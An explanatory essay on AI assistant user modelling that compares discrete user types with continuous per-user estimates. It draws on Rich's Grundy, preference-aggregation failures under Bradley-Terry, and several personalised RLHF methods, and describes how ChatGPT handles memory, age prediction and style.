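# Should AI assistants model users as discrete types or as continuous individuals?

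## What an assistant's model of its user is

A user model is whatever a system stores or infers about a user and uses to adapt its behaviour. Shopping sites have one, and so do tutoring programs that skip exercises a pupil has already mastered. AI assistants such as ChatGPT need one for the same reason a librarian does. When a stranger asks for books about China, the right ones depend on whether the stranger is a small child, a student with a term paper or someone planning a holiday.

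Designers can sort users into types, a small number of categories whose members the system treats alike, or keep a separate estimate of each user on continuous scales. Compromises between the two are common. The choice affects how accurately an assistant predicts what people want, how it treats people with unusual needs, how much it stereotypes, and how easily it could manipulate someone.

*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979), the source of the library example, described three dimensions that still classify designs quite well. A model may describe one typical user or each individual. The user may supply the information, or the system may infer it from behaviour. The information may be short-term, like the current topic, or long-term, like a person's education.

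### Where the user model sits

An assistant built on a language model can store information about a user in several ways. The simplest is a list of remembered facts ("is vegetarian", "has a Sony camera"), which the software adds to the model's input. Another is a written profile, which condenses many conversations into a page of prose. Users can read and correct both.

A user vector, a list of numbers that places one user on several continuous scales, is harder to inspect. Designers may name the scales in advance, or a training procedure may find the scales that best predict people's choices, in which case nobody may know what a given number means. A designer can also make the reward model, which scores responses during training, depend on the user, so that the same answer scores high for one person and low for another.

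Some user modelling needs no storage. A person who pastes in an error message and writes in short sentences tends to get a short, technical reply, because the language model responds to cues in the conversation. It sometimes uses them to estimate attributes internally, such as the user's age or education.

Where an assistant stores its model of a user doesn't determine whether the model describes a type or an individual. A written profile can contain a type, such as "typical busy executive," on one line and an individual preference, such as "wants about 100 words, no greeting," on the next.

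### One user in three representations

Suppose an assistant adapts only the length and warmth of its answers, each on a scale from −5 to +5. Its designers model two types of user. "Professionals" want short, rather cool answers (length −4, warmth −2), and "learners" want long, warm ones (+4, +3). A user named Ana likes fairly long, slightly cool answers (+2, −1).

- **As a type**, Ana is a learner, since that is the nearer of the two. She gets (+4, +3), exactly what every other learner gets.
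- **Under soft membership**, a user belongs to several types in proportions that add up to one. The best fit for Ana is about 60% learner and 40% professional, which gives a length of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−4) = 0.8 and a warmth of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−2) = 1. This is closer, but still too warm.
- **As a user vector**, Ana is simply (+2, −1).

Soft membership can't match Ana exactly because every blend of two types lies on the straight line between them, and she is off that line. Adding types enlarges the region that blends can cover, but no blend can match a user outside it. A user vector can represent any point, but the assistant has to estimate both numbers from what Ana does, and after two or three messages its guess may well be worse than "learner". In general, with K types and d scales, a type is one label, soft membership is K − 1 free numbers, and a user vector is d numbers.

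A soft membership such as "60% learner" can mean that Ana's tastes are a blend, or that she is wholly one type or the other and the system is unsure which. A medium-length answer is about right if her tastes are a blend, but if she is wholly one type, it suits neither possibility, and the assistant would do better to ask her.

### Three questions that people run together

How people actually differ is a question for psychology. Some categories might be taxa, which exist in the population itself, while others are only lines that somebody drew across a continuum.

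How a system should represent differences between users depends mostly on data. When each person has supplied very little, types can predict better than individual estimates, even in a population with no natural groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) introduces types for this reason. It calls learning at the level of individuals impractical with finite data, so it groups people whose rewards are similar. The paper doesn't try to show that people come in natural kinds, because its approach doesn't require that.

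A system doesn't have to use a precise estimate of a user precisely. Age is continuous, for example, but a rule about adult content needs a cut-off. In other cases, the system should ignore a difference it knows about. Shirali and colleagues note that one policy for everybody may be preferable where broadly accepted truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

Answering one of these questions gives only weak evidence about the others. Even if psychologists showed that personality has no natural types, an engineer with three data points per user might still be right to model users as types.

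### Grundy

The type approach in computing goes back to Grundy, a program that Elaine Rich wrote in the 1970s to recommend novels. Grundy had little or no information about new users, a problem engineers now call a cold start. Rich wanted to avoid a long questionnaire, partly because psychologists had found that people describe themselves unreliably. Instead, she used stereotypes, which are bundles of characteristics that tend to occur together.

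Grundy stored each characteristic as a value, usually from −5 to +5, with a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. The SPORTS-PERSON stereotype, for instance, set the taste for thrills at 5 (rating 700) and romance at −5 (rating 500). Triggers in what the user typed activated stereotypes. The name John activated MAN, and the words the user then chose to describe himself activated others. Several stereotypes could be active at once, and when their values on a numerical scale differed, Grundy averaged them, weighted by the confidence ratings. For one woman who called herself a feminist and an intellectual, Grundy combined three stereotypes into a piety score of −3, with a rating of only 423 because the stereotypes conflicted.

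Grundy, the founding system of the type approach, used stereotypes to build a profile of each individual user, so it could treat people in the same category differently. Much of the profile was on continuous scales, and more specific information from the dialogue could override the stereotypes. When one user described himself as Jewish, Grundy inferred an interest in religious questions and offered a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. When he turned it down, the program checked its reasons with him one at a time, starting with the least certain, until he confirmed that the relationship of man to God did not interest him. It then changed that entry in his profile. *Users are individuals* (Rich, 1983) later made the same point, arguing that people often vary too much for a model of one typical user to suffice.

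Grundy also revised the stereotypes themselves. Each time it learned something about a user, it adjusted every stereotype that had made a prediction on that point:

new value = (c × old value + value just learned) / (c + 1)

The constant c is large so that one unusual reader changes a stereotype only slightly. With c = 9, a reader with a value of −5 moves a stereotype's value from +5 to +4. The program raised its confidence ratings when a prediction held and lowered them when it failed. It also adjusted the ratings of the triggers, because it could not determine whether the stereotype was wrong or had been applied to the wrong person.

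Over 23 users, only the stereotypes that Grundy used most often had time to change. The MAN stereotype began with high values for fast plots and suspense, and both dropped considerably. Rich had written it to describe all adult American men, but the men who used Grundy were mostly intellectuals who liked philosophical novels and classics. The revised stereotype, still labeled MAN, was more accurate for Grundy's users and presumably less accurate for men in general.

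Users said they might like 72% of the books that Grundy chose with its user model (102 of 141), compared with 47% of those it picked at random (54 of 114). Some of this gap may come from how Grundy described the books, because it also used the model to choose which features to mention, while in the random condition it described random features. Users also didn't have to read the books. In a narrower test, stereotypes predicted that ten users would care about the conflict between art and science, and nine did. The tenth had no interest in it, despite fitting three stereotypes that all predicted interest.

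### Why one reward for everybody fails

Rich wrote Grundy's stereotypes by hand. Developers of modern assistants instead learn much of what counts as a good answer from people's choices. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. From many such choices a training procedure fits a reward model, which gives each response a score r, and the developers then train the assistant towards high-scoring responses. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

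P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The chance of choosing A depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1 point, 95% when A leads by 3 and 98% when A leads by 4, so the effect of each extra point shrinks quickly.

The standard formula has a single r for the whole population. Shirali and colleagues use an example about summary length to show what can go wrong. In their example, three equally common types of user have the following true rewards.

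| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average. When these people compare medium with long, type A picks medium only 5% of the time, but types B and C each pick it 73% of the time, so medium wins 50.3% of comparisons overall. By symmetry, it also beats short. Training on only the pooled choices therefore ranks medium first.

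The problem arises because the curve flattens, so pairwise choices record who prefers what but lose most of the information about how strongly. In rewards, type A's loss of 3 points outweighs the two gains of 1 point each. In choices, type A's strong dislike pulls medium 45 percentage points below an even split, but the two mild preferences raise it by 23 points each, which together slightly outweighs the dislike.

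Medium-length summaries come first in this example only when the third, nearly indifferent group is included, and even then the margin is tiny. With only types A and B, one preferring long summaries and the other short, medium wins 39% of its comparisons and comes last, as it should. The example therefore proves that the failure can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

In a less artificial example, Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who chose neither party. Standard training would rank first an answer that was only the second or third choice of each group, while a different answer had the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each answer came up for comparison changed which answer ranked first.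 Their analysis centres on direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the assistant on choices without a separate reward model, but they say similar conclusions hold for the older method, which uses one.

The paper proves that nobody can recover the average reward from anonymous choices, however many there are. But knowing only that two choices came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction.

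Even a perfect model of the average user misses most of the available value. In the summary example, the best single length earns 1.33 per user, while an assistant that knew each user's type could earn 4, 4 and 1, an average of 3. That difference is the whole reason to have a user model, and it doesn't favour either discrete types or continuous individuals. One way to capture it is a mixture reward model, which learns a reward model for each type together with the assignment of users to types. Another is a low-rank reward model, which gives each user their own weighted sum of a few shared scoring functions. Shirali and colleagues start from types but point to individualised reward models as the way to be accurate with less data, although these require considerable training and storage.

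### What ChatGPT does in late 2026

ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, combines several of these representations in one product.

ChatGPT's memory is closest to a written profile. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version, in April 2024, saved separate facts, mostly when the user gave a clear cue, such as asking it to remember something. These facts went out of date. For example, a trip to Singapore was still listed as upcoming long after the user had come home. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past chats, and in 2026 it made a stronger version of that process the basis of memory. Users can read and correct a summary of the result. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, and warns that the summary may omit things that memory can still use.

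Age is treated differently, as a type in the strict sense. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that uses signals such as general topics, times of day and the age of the account to classify an account as under 18 or as 18 and over. The prediction can override a date of birth the user has given, and it can change later. Accounts in the younger category get extra safeguards, for example against graphic violence and romantic roleplay. An adult placed there by mistake can correct the error with a live selfie or an identity document. In December 2025, when the system was in the early stages of its rollout, OpenAI said that it would default to the under-18 experience when it was not confident of someone's age. The reason for using a type here lies in the third question, how to act, and not in a belief that people change in kind when they turn 18.

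Users can also choose a style. OpenAI offers a default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. A saved memory that conflicts with the chosen style may override it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that users can separately turn warmth, enthusiasm and the use of lists or emojis up or down, so ChatGPT offers both a short menu of types and a crude set of scales.

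OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave, including how they should adapt to users. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) allowed some rules to vary with characteristics of the user, such as age. It let a user's history implicitly override default guidelines, but did not let personalisation override anything ranked above a guideline. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version, published on 29 October 2026, has a subsection called "consider context carefully" on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of a person's intentions and preferences. The new version also drops most of the detailed style guidance, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, explains that style should now follow users' own preferences more closely. The Spec describes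 intended behaviour, and Cornelißen notes that, according to OpenAI itself, the models in production do not yet fully meet it.

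## The case for sorting users into types

The main argument for types is that they pool scarce data. Suppose 10,000 people have each compared 20 pairs of answers. A separate estimate for each person would rest on only 20 choices. If developers sort them into five equal types, each type's reward model learns from 40,000 choices, and a newcomer who has made only two or three can benefit from all of them. The drawback is that the assistant ignores whatever sets a person apart from the rest of their type. That is often acceptable when choices are few and noisy, because an estimate from 20 choices would get much of what sets the person apart wrong anyway.

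*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) argues for clustering users as a compromise, because a reward model for every user would be impractical and a single model for everybody isn't optimal. Shirali and colleagues group people for much the same reason.

A recent robotics experiment supports the argument. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 users who marked short clips of a moving robot as good or bad. All the users cared about the same three qualities (for example, stability, energy efficiency and a regular gait) but weighted them differently, and each labelled only 50 or 100 clips. The researchers' method, PREC, sorted the users into two, three or five types and trained one controller per type. With three or five types, satisfaction was higher than when each user had a separately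 trained controller, both on average and among the worst-off 30% of users. This largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. Because the users were simulated with formulas, this is weak evidence about real people, and Kim and colleagues accept that individual models can do better when data are abundant.

### Types that people can inspect

Kim and colleagues also argue that a small number of types is easier to regulate. Their example is the powered exoskeleton, which helps people with weak legs to walk. The US Food and Drug Administration requires software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for the medical versions. A manufacturer can do this for five controllers, but hardly for a separate one for every customer. Their method therefore lets the company choose the number of types, so it can use fewer where regulators are stricter.

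A developer can run its full set of safety tests on five variants of an AI assistant and publish the results for each. With a million variants, it can test only a sample and hope that the rest behave similarly. Even when every variant has been tested, an audit also has to check whether the system assigns people to the right type, because a variant that is safe for adults may be unsafe for a child whom the system has mistaken for an adult.

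Types can also have names, which makes them easier to debate. Parents, teenagers and legislators can discuss whether ChatGPT should treat 17-year-olds differently from adults, which they couldn't do with an unnamed number in a learned user vector. But when an algorithm finds the types, it calls them "group 1" and "group 2", so somebody has to label them based on what their members chose, and the labels can mislead. Grundy's MAN stereotype kept its name long after it had come to describe mostly intellectual readers.

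Storage is a weaker argument for types, because a system can treat people as individuals by storing a vector of 20 numbers for each user, which takes up almost no space. Types save a lot of storage only when the alternative is a separate model for each user. A reward model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so five types would need 70 gigabytes, while a million individual models would need 14 petabytes.

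### What a type reveals about a person

A type label reveals little about a user's identity. If a million users are split evenly among five types, knowing someone's type still leaves 200,000 candidates. A user vector with ten scales of ten levels each has ten billion possible values, more than there are people on Earth, so a vector that detailed may identify someone almost as well as a name. Once the system has chosen a type, it can also, in principle, delete the conversations it based that choice on.

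Learning the types does require records of individuals. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) points out that these methods need data showing which choices came from the same person, while ordinary reward training doesn't. A developer could reduce the problem by learning the types from paid volunteers, then using ordinary users' data only to assign them to a type. Even so, a system that can revise its assignments, as ChatGPT's age prediction does, has to keep monitoring users for new evidence. The label itself may also be sensitive, such as "probably under 18".

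The privacy argument applies well to what an assistant stores about its users from day to day, but much less well to how developers build the assistant.

### How an algorithm finds types

Finding types from choices looks circular. To sort people, the developers need a reward model for each type, but to train those models they need to know who belongs to which type. Expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical technique, gets around this by alternating between the two. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied it to language models as follows:

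1. Start with one rough reward model per type.
2. For each person, calculate how probable each reward model makes all of that person's choices taken together, and assign the person to the model that gives the highest figure.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people now assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Suppose a user has made three choices. One reward model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.336. Another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.14. The procedure assigns the user to the first type because its product is higher, even though the second model gave the last choice a higher probability. The whole procedure produces a mixture reward model.

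Many versions of the technique estimate the probability that a user belongs to each type. If the two types are equally common, they would give this user a 71% chance of belonging to one and a 29% chance of belonging to the other. This is soft membership in the sense of uncertainty about a single true type. Kim and colleagues use a "leaky" method that falls between hard and soft membership. Each user has one type, but their labels also count a little when the algorithm retrains the other types. This stabilizes types with few members, which might otherwise fit the quirks of two or three people.

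PREC groups users better because it sorts and trains at the same time. Kim and colleagues compared it with methods that first estimate each person's preferences and then cluster the estimates. They scored the groupings from −1 to 1, with higher scores for tighter, better-separated groups. With five types, PREC scored 0.54 and the best other method scored 0.27, even though that method had access to the three qualities users actually cared about and PREC did not. Estimates from 50 labels per person were apparently too noisy to sort people by.

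None of this guarantees that the types are right. Kim and colleagues prove that no round of their procedure makes its own objective worse, but the procedure can still settle on a poor grouping. Shirali and colleagues criticise a related method for the same weakness, and add that recovering the true types requires further assumptions.

### Two planted types

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their procedure on users simulated by prompting GPT-4 to have particular preferences. Each of three datasets combined two groups of 40 users, with 30 users from each group used for training and 10 for testing. The algorithm had to find two types, and after four iterations it had sorted every user correctly.

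They also trained a single reward model on everyone's choices and varied how far one group outnumbered the other. Accuracy here is the share of test choices the model predicts correctly.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 |

At 10:1 the model predicts the minority's preferences less accurately than chance, so training an assistant on it would tend to push answers away from what these users want. Most of the decline happens between 1:1 and 2:1. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward model's error on a distinctive group's true preferences has a minimum proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the population. That minimum less than doubles between 1:1 and 10:1, so the theorem is consistent with the direction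 of the drop but doesn't explain why it was so steep.

The experiment is good evidence that one reward model can fail a minority. It is much weaker evidence for types, because the researchers put two groups in the data and set the algorithm to look for two, which it found. The test shows that the algorithm works on sharply separated groups, but whether people form such groups is a question for psychology.

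### Training for the worst-off type

A developer with a reward model for each type could train a separate assistant for each, as Kim and colleagues did with their robot controllers. Chakraborty and colleagues instead train one assistant for everybody. In each round, they calculate the average reward that the current assistant earns from each type, then adjust the assistant to please the type with the lowest average more. The method has "max-min" in its name because it maximises this minimum. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the original model.

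GPT-4 compared the trained assistants' answers with the original model's, judging by each group's preferences. On the first dataset, the max-min assistant won 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. An assistant trained on a single reward model at 10:1 won 55.1% of the time for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. The other two datasets gave similar results, so it seems that protecting the minority did not make the assistant worse for the majority.

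However, the max-min assistant learned its types from an even split of users, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model also trained on an even split, which won 56% and 52%. On the other two datasets, the max-min assistant's advantage over such a model was only about 1 to 3 points, which means little in a test with 50 prompts.

Shirali and colleagues have a more basic objection: choices can't reveal who is worst off. In their example of the three types with different tastes in summaries, the lowest reward that any type gets is 0 from short summaries, 1 from medium and 0 from long, so max-min picks medium. Adding 5 to all the rewards of types B and C changes nobody's choices, because choices depend only on differences between rewards, so choice data can't show which version is correct. But type A, with rewards of 0, 1 and 4, is now the worst off whatever the length, and max-min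 picks long.

Ranking by the average avoids the problem, because the added constants raise the average of all three lengths equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, the only rules with this property are weighted sums of the types' rewards, plus a constant, so max-min does not qualify.

A defender of max-min could fix the zero point by convention, for example by measuring each type's gain over the original assistant. The calculation then has a definite answer, but it assumes that every type starts equally well off. That is a moral or factual assumption that choices don't support, though it may still be reasonable. Shirali and colleagues call aggregation a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

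The objection is serious for MaxMin-RLHF but not for types in general. It applies equally to a system that models each user separately and then trains for the unhappiest one, and it doesn't apply when each type gets its own assistant.

### Types as an approximation

Sorting people into types can be defended in theory even if people don't naturally fall into them. Economists often divide workers or firms into a few types for convenience. *Discretizing Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2022) examines when this works even though the real differences are continuous.

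Their method first summarises each person in a few statistics, such as average wage and the share of years in work. It sorts people on these statistics with k-means, an algorithm that forms K groups so that members lie as close as possible to their group's average. It then uses the groups only to reduce the number of parameters in the economic model, fitting one set per group instead of one per person.

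Sorting users into types by statistics of their behaviour works only if the differences between people come from a small number of underlying dimensions. The researcher doesn't have to know what these dimensions are or how they affect behaviour. The statistics must also be informative enough that two people with the same long-run statistics always match on those dimensions. An assistant that sorted users only by the length of their messages would fail this condition if people with very different tastes wrote equally long messages. The number of groups must also grow with the data.

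Under these conditions, the average squared gap between a person's true long-run statistics and the estimate for their group is at most of the order of

1/T + 1/K^(2/d)

where T is the number of observations per person. The term 1/T comes from noise, and adding groups doesn't reduce it. The other term is the cost of treating different people alike, and it depends heavily on d. With one dimension, doubling the number of groups cuts this cost to a quarter. With two dimensions, doubling halves it. With ten, halving it takes 32 times as many groups.

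A researcher needs roughly T^(d/2) groups to reduce the error from grouping to the level of the noise, where T is the number of observations per person and d is the number of dimensions on which people differ. Ignoring constant factors, 100 observations per person would require 10 groups for one dimension, 100 for two and 10,000 for four, at which point there may be as many groups as people.

Bonhomme and colleagues illustrate the method with 1,000 simulated workers over 5 to 30 periods. Grouping the workers gave less biased results than a conventional method with a separate parameter for each worker. This was partly because the grouping used both wages and employment to identify similar workers, while the conventional method used only employment. A better individual method might have used both.

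This argument supports sorting AI assistants' users into types, but only under certain conditions. If people's tastes in answers vary along one or two dimensions, a modest number of types can capture most of the variation, whether or not the types exist in nature, but types are a poor approximation if tastes vary along ten. The theorem also assumes many observations per person, so it gives little guarantee for a user who has sent three messages. It also doesn't cover a menu that stays at five styles however much the developer learns.

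### How many types?

Bonhomme and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest number of types for which the remaining spread within each type is no larger than the noise in each person's statistics. Splitting further would mostly sort people by chance.

Aouad and colleagues found that adding types can quickly stop helping. They ran the clustering procedure from MaxMin-RLHF on a population with no built-in types. It consisted of 200 "digital twins", each a language model prompted with one real American's answers to a long survey. They drew 4,000 users from these twins, with repeats, and had each user compare five pairs of answers. Using two types gave a better estimate of the population's average preferences than a single reward model, but performance got worse with three and five types. Aouad and colleagues suggest that each type had too little data, or that the algorithm settled on a poor grouping.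 Five comparisons are also very little information for sorting a user into a type.

The paper's own method beat every version of the clustering without using data on who made which choice. It trains the reward model to predict which answer most people prefer, ignoring the size of the majority. If tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, this provably recovers the average ranking. In the experiment, where tastes weren't exactly symmetric, it cut disagreement with the true average from about 12% of pairs to 8%. Developers who only want the average therefore don't need types. But the experiment didn't measure how well two or five types would serve the individual twins, which is what matters for an assistant that adapts to its users.

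In the robot experiment, by contrast, three and five types worked at least as well as two. The right number seems to depend on how much data each person supplies and what the types are for. A regulator may have reasons to want fewer types than the data would support.

### Small types

Types are supposed to keep minority preferences from being averaged away, but a small type suffers from the same shortage of data that types were meant to solve. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an experiment from the MaxMin-RLHF paper in which most users want positive film reviews and a minority wants concise ones. The max-min assistant served the minority worse as they shrank its share, and served the two groups almost equally well only when that share was at least about 20%. This happens because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a reward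 model trained on 1% of the choices has about ten times the margin of error of one trained on all of them.

Their solution is to have all types use the same few scoring functions, which the system learns from everyone's choices, and to give each type its own weights for combining them. Learning a few weights takes much less data than learning a whole reward model.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared this with separate reward models on two tasks. In film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority mainly wanted positive ones, with some preference for brevity. In school mathematics, both groups cared somewhat about correctness, but the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted every step explained. The table gives the minority's average score. An assistant trained on the true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

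| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared functions | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

In reviews, sharing helps most where the minority is smallest, as expected. In mathematics, it helps most when the minority is 5% and does worse than separate models once the minority reaches 15%. Its mathematics score is highest when the minority has the least data, which the theory doesn't predict. The scores for separate models also vary erratically, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training. Both tasks gave the two groups something in common by design, and the method takes advantage of such similarities.

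The comparison also relied on knowing in advance who belonged to the minority. Finding a type that makes up 1% of users is harder, because an algorithm limited to two types may explain more choices by splitting the majority than by giving the minority its own type.

Sharing scoring functions across types is still a good answer to the shortage of data in small types, but each type then becomes a short list of weights on the shared functions. If every person gets their own list, the result is a low-rank reward model with no types.

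## The case for a separate estimate of each user

The main argument for estimating each user separately is that people mostly differ by degree, so any boundary between types separates people who are almost alike. For example, the assistant that sorts users into professionals (length −4, warmth −2) and learners (length +4, warmth +3) gives long, warm answers to a user at (+0.2, +0.5), who is slightly nearer to the learners. It gives short, cool answers to a user at (−0.2, +0.5), who is slightly nearer to the professionals. Their answers differ by 8 points in length even though their tastes differ by only 0.4.

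Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, object that predefined groups can also hide differences between their members. And a hard type responds badly to new evidence. It stays the same until the evidence pushes the user over a boundary, and then everything changes at once, while a continuous estimate can move a little with every choice. (Soft membership can too, so this counts only against hard types.)

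Types also multiply quickly when tastes combine. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) simulated users with seven attributes, each with two opposite traits, such as wanting verbose or concise answers. Giving each user two traits produced 84 different users. If a user could have either trait or neither on each of the seven attributes, there would be 2,187. A user vector needs only seven numbers to describe any of these users, including combinations nobody anticipated.

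### A shared starting point plus a personal offset

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give each user a vector that the language model receives ahead of the prompt, in the same numerical form as words. For user i it is

e_i = e_0 + o_i

where e_0 is the same for everybody and o_i is the user's personal offset. Their method, P-RLHF, learns these vectors together with the language model. It trains on each choice twice, once with the user's own vector and once with e_0 alone, so that e_0 captures what people have in common. A new user gets e_0, plus any description they have written of themselves, which the model reads as text.

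In one test, Li and colleagues replaced the judgements of ten workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. Standard training predicted 75% of the majority's choices and 25% of the minority's, while P-RLHF predicted 89% and 94%. For workers outside the training data, both methods scored 55%, because P-RLHF had no offset for them.

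The trained model then gave the three minority workers empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as ideal behaviour because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who always prefers the shorter text should like an empty one best. But a real person who always picks the shorter of two summaries presumably still wants a summary. Continuous scales in general carry this danger, because a system can follow one far beyond any response the user has judged.

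Li and colleagues also used PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries. GPT-4o played the part of 20 of these people and judged 76 pairs of answers. P-RLHF beat standard training in 64% of them, even though both had the users' written profiles. Versions that made each user's vector a weighted blend of shared vectors won 62% with 10 shared vectors and 66% with 100. Because 76 comparisons are too few to distinguish these three results, the test supports personalisation but doesn't show that individual offsets work better than blends.

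### Inferring a vector from past choices

P-RLHF has to train further before it can give a new user an offset. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, avoid this with an encoder, a network that turns a handful of choices into a user vector. Variational preference learning works as follows:

1. The encoder reads several pairs of responses and which one the user chose from each.
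2. For every number in the user vector, it outputs a best guess and a margin of uncertainty.
3. The system draws a vector from within that uncertainty and passes it to the reward model, which uses it to score responses.
4. Training adjusts both networks to predict the user's choices better, with a penalty for moving the vector away from a standard bell curve centred on zero.

Once the system is trained, a new user only has to answer a few questions (two to eight in the language tests). The system can use its uncertainty to pick the most informative ones. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way gave the same performance with half as many questions.

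With two simulated users, one judging answers by helpfulness and the other by honesty, the method predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for a single reward model. With four users, it predicted 61%, compared with 53%. But these users represented two or four distinct types, and the researchers had removed the pairs of answers on which all the users agreed. In the two-user test, the vectors also formed clusters that matched the types. The tests therefore show that the method can find types without being told how many there are, but not that it can represent people who differ by degree.

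*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that the reward model can learn to ignore the user vector. The model can often predict choices fairly well from the prompt and responses alone, and the training penalty on user vectors is smallest when every user has the same one. With four simulated types, this happened at every setting they tried, and accuracy was about 57%, the same as for a single reward model. Their main remedy creates an opposite of each user by swapping the chosen and rejected responses, then trains the encoder to give that opposite a mirror-image vector. Together with two other changes, this raised accuracy to about 62%. A developer who doesn't check for the problem could believe an assistant is personalised when it applies the same reward to every user.

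### Weighting shared scoring functions

A low-rank reward model has a simpler structure:

r_u(x, y) = sum over k of w_uk × φ_k(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, φ_k is one of the shared scoring functions, and w_uk is user u's weight on it. Bose and colleagues call their version LoRe, and Shenfeld and colleagues call theirs PReF.

Suppose there are two scoring functions, brevity and warmth, and someone asks why their cake sank. Response A is a blunt diagnosis, with brevity 3 and warmth 1. Response B is longer and more sympathetic, with brevity 1 and warmth 2. Three users rank them differently:

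| User | Weight on brevity | Weight on warmth | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 82% |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Dev | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 12% |

Now a new user, Eva, arrives, and the system starts her at 0.5 on both weights. That puts A ahead by 0.5 points, a 62% chance of choosing it, but Eva chooses B. A simple rule for updating each weight is

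new weight = old weight + 0.2 × (outcome − predicted chance) × (A's score − B's score on that function)

where the outcome is 1 if she picks A and 0 if she picks B. Her weight on brevity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and her weight on warmth rises from 0.5 to 0.62. The predicted chance that she would choose A drops to 47%. Had she chosen A, as expected, it would have risen only to 71%. LoRe and PReF actually refit the weights to all of a user's choices together, but the direction of the change is the same.

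Eva's choice doesn't show whether she dislikes brevity or likes warmth, so the rule changes both weights. Another pair with the same contrast wouldn't resolve this. A better pair would have one response that is both briefer and much warmer than the other. PReF creates such pairs by calculating which combination of weights is most uncertain and generating two responses that differ in that direction. With 15 questions chosen this way, it did as well as with more than 40 random ones.

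Both methods learn the scoring functions and the weights together from many users' choices, so nobody has to choose qualities such as brevity and warmth in advance. For a new user, they keep the functions fixed and estimate only the weights, which is why a few choices can be enough. Using more functions can describe tastes in more detail, but estimating the weights then takes more choices. With 40 choices per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six functions.

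*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines this structure with an encoder that infers a range of plausible positions for the user, then derives the weights from that range.

### What the low-rank models achieved

Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on one set of users and tested it on an equal number of new users. The table shows the share of the new users' choices that each model predicted correctly.

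| New users | Choices from each | Single reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated, sharply different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| 1,000 simulated, more similar tastes | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| 20 real, Reddit summaries | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| 643 real, PRISM conversations | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The gain on PRISM is surprising, since four choices reveal little about a person. Some of it may come from better shared functions rather than the individual weights. On the Reddit summaries, the gain shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each training user supplied 150 choices instead of 100, mostly because the single reward model improved.

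These results are good evidence for personalisation but weak evidence against types, because Bose and colleagues didn't compare LoRe with a separate reward model for each type. In the simulations, LoRe gained most when each user closely matched one of ten underlying reward models, and types should work well in that situation too.

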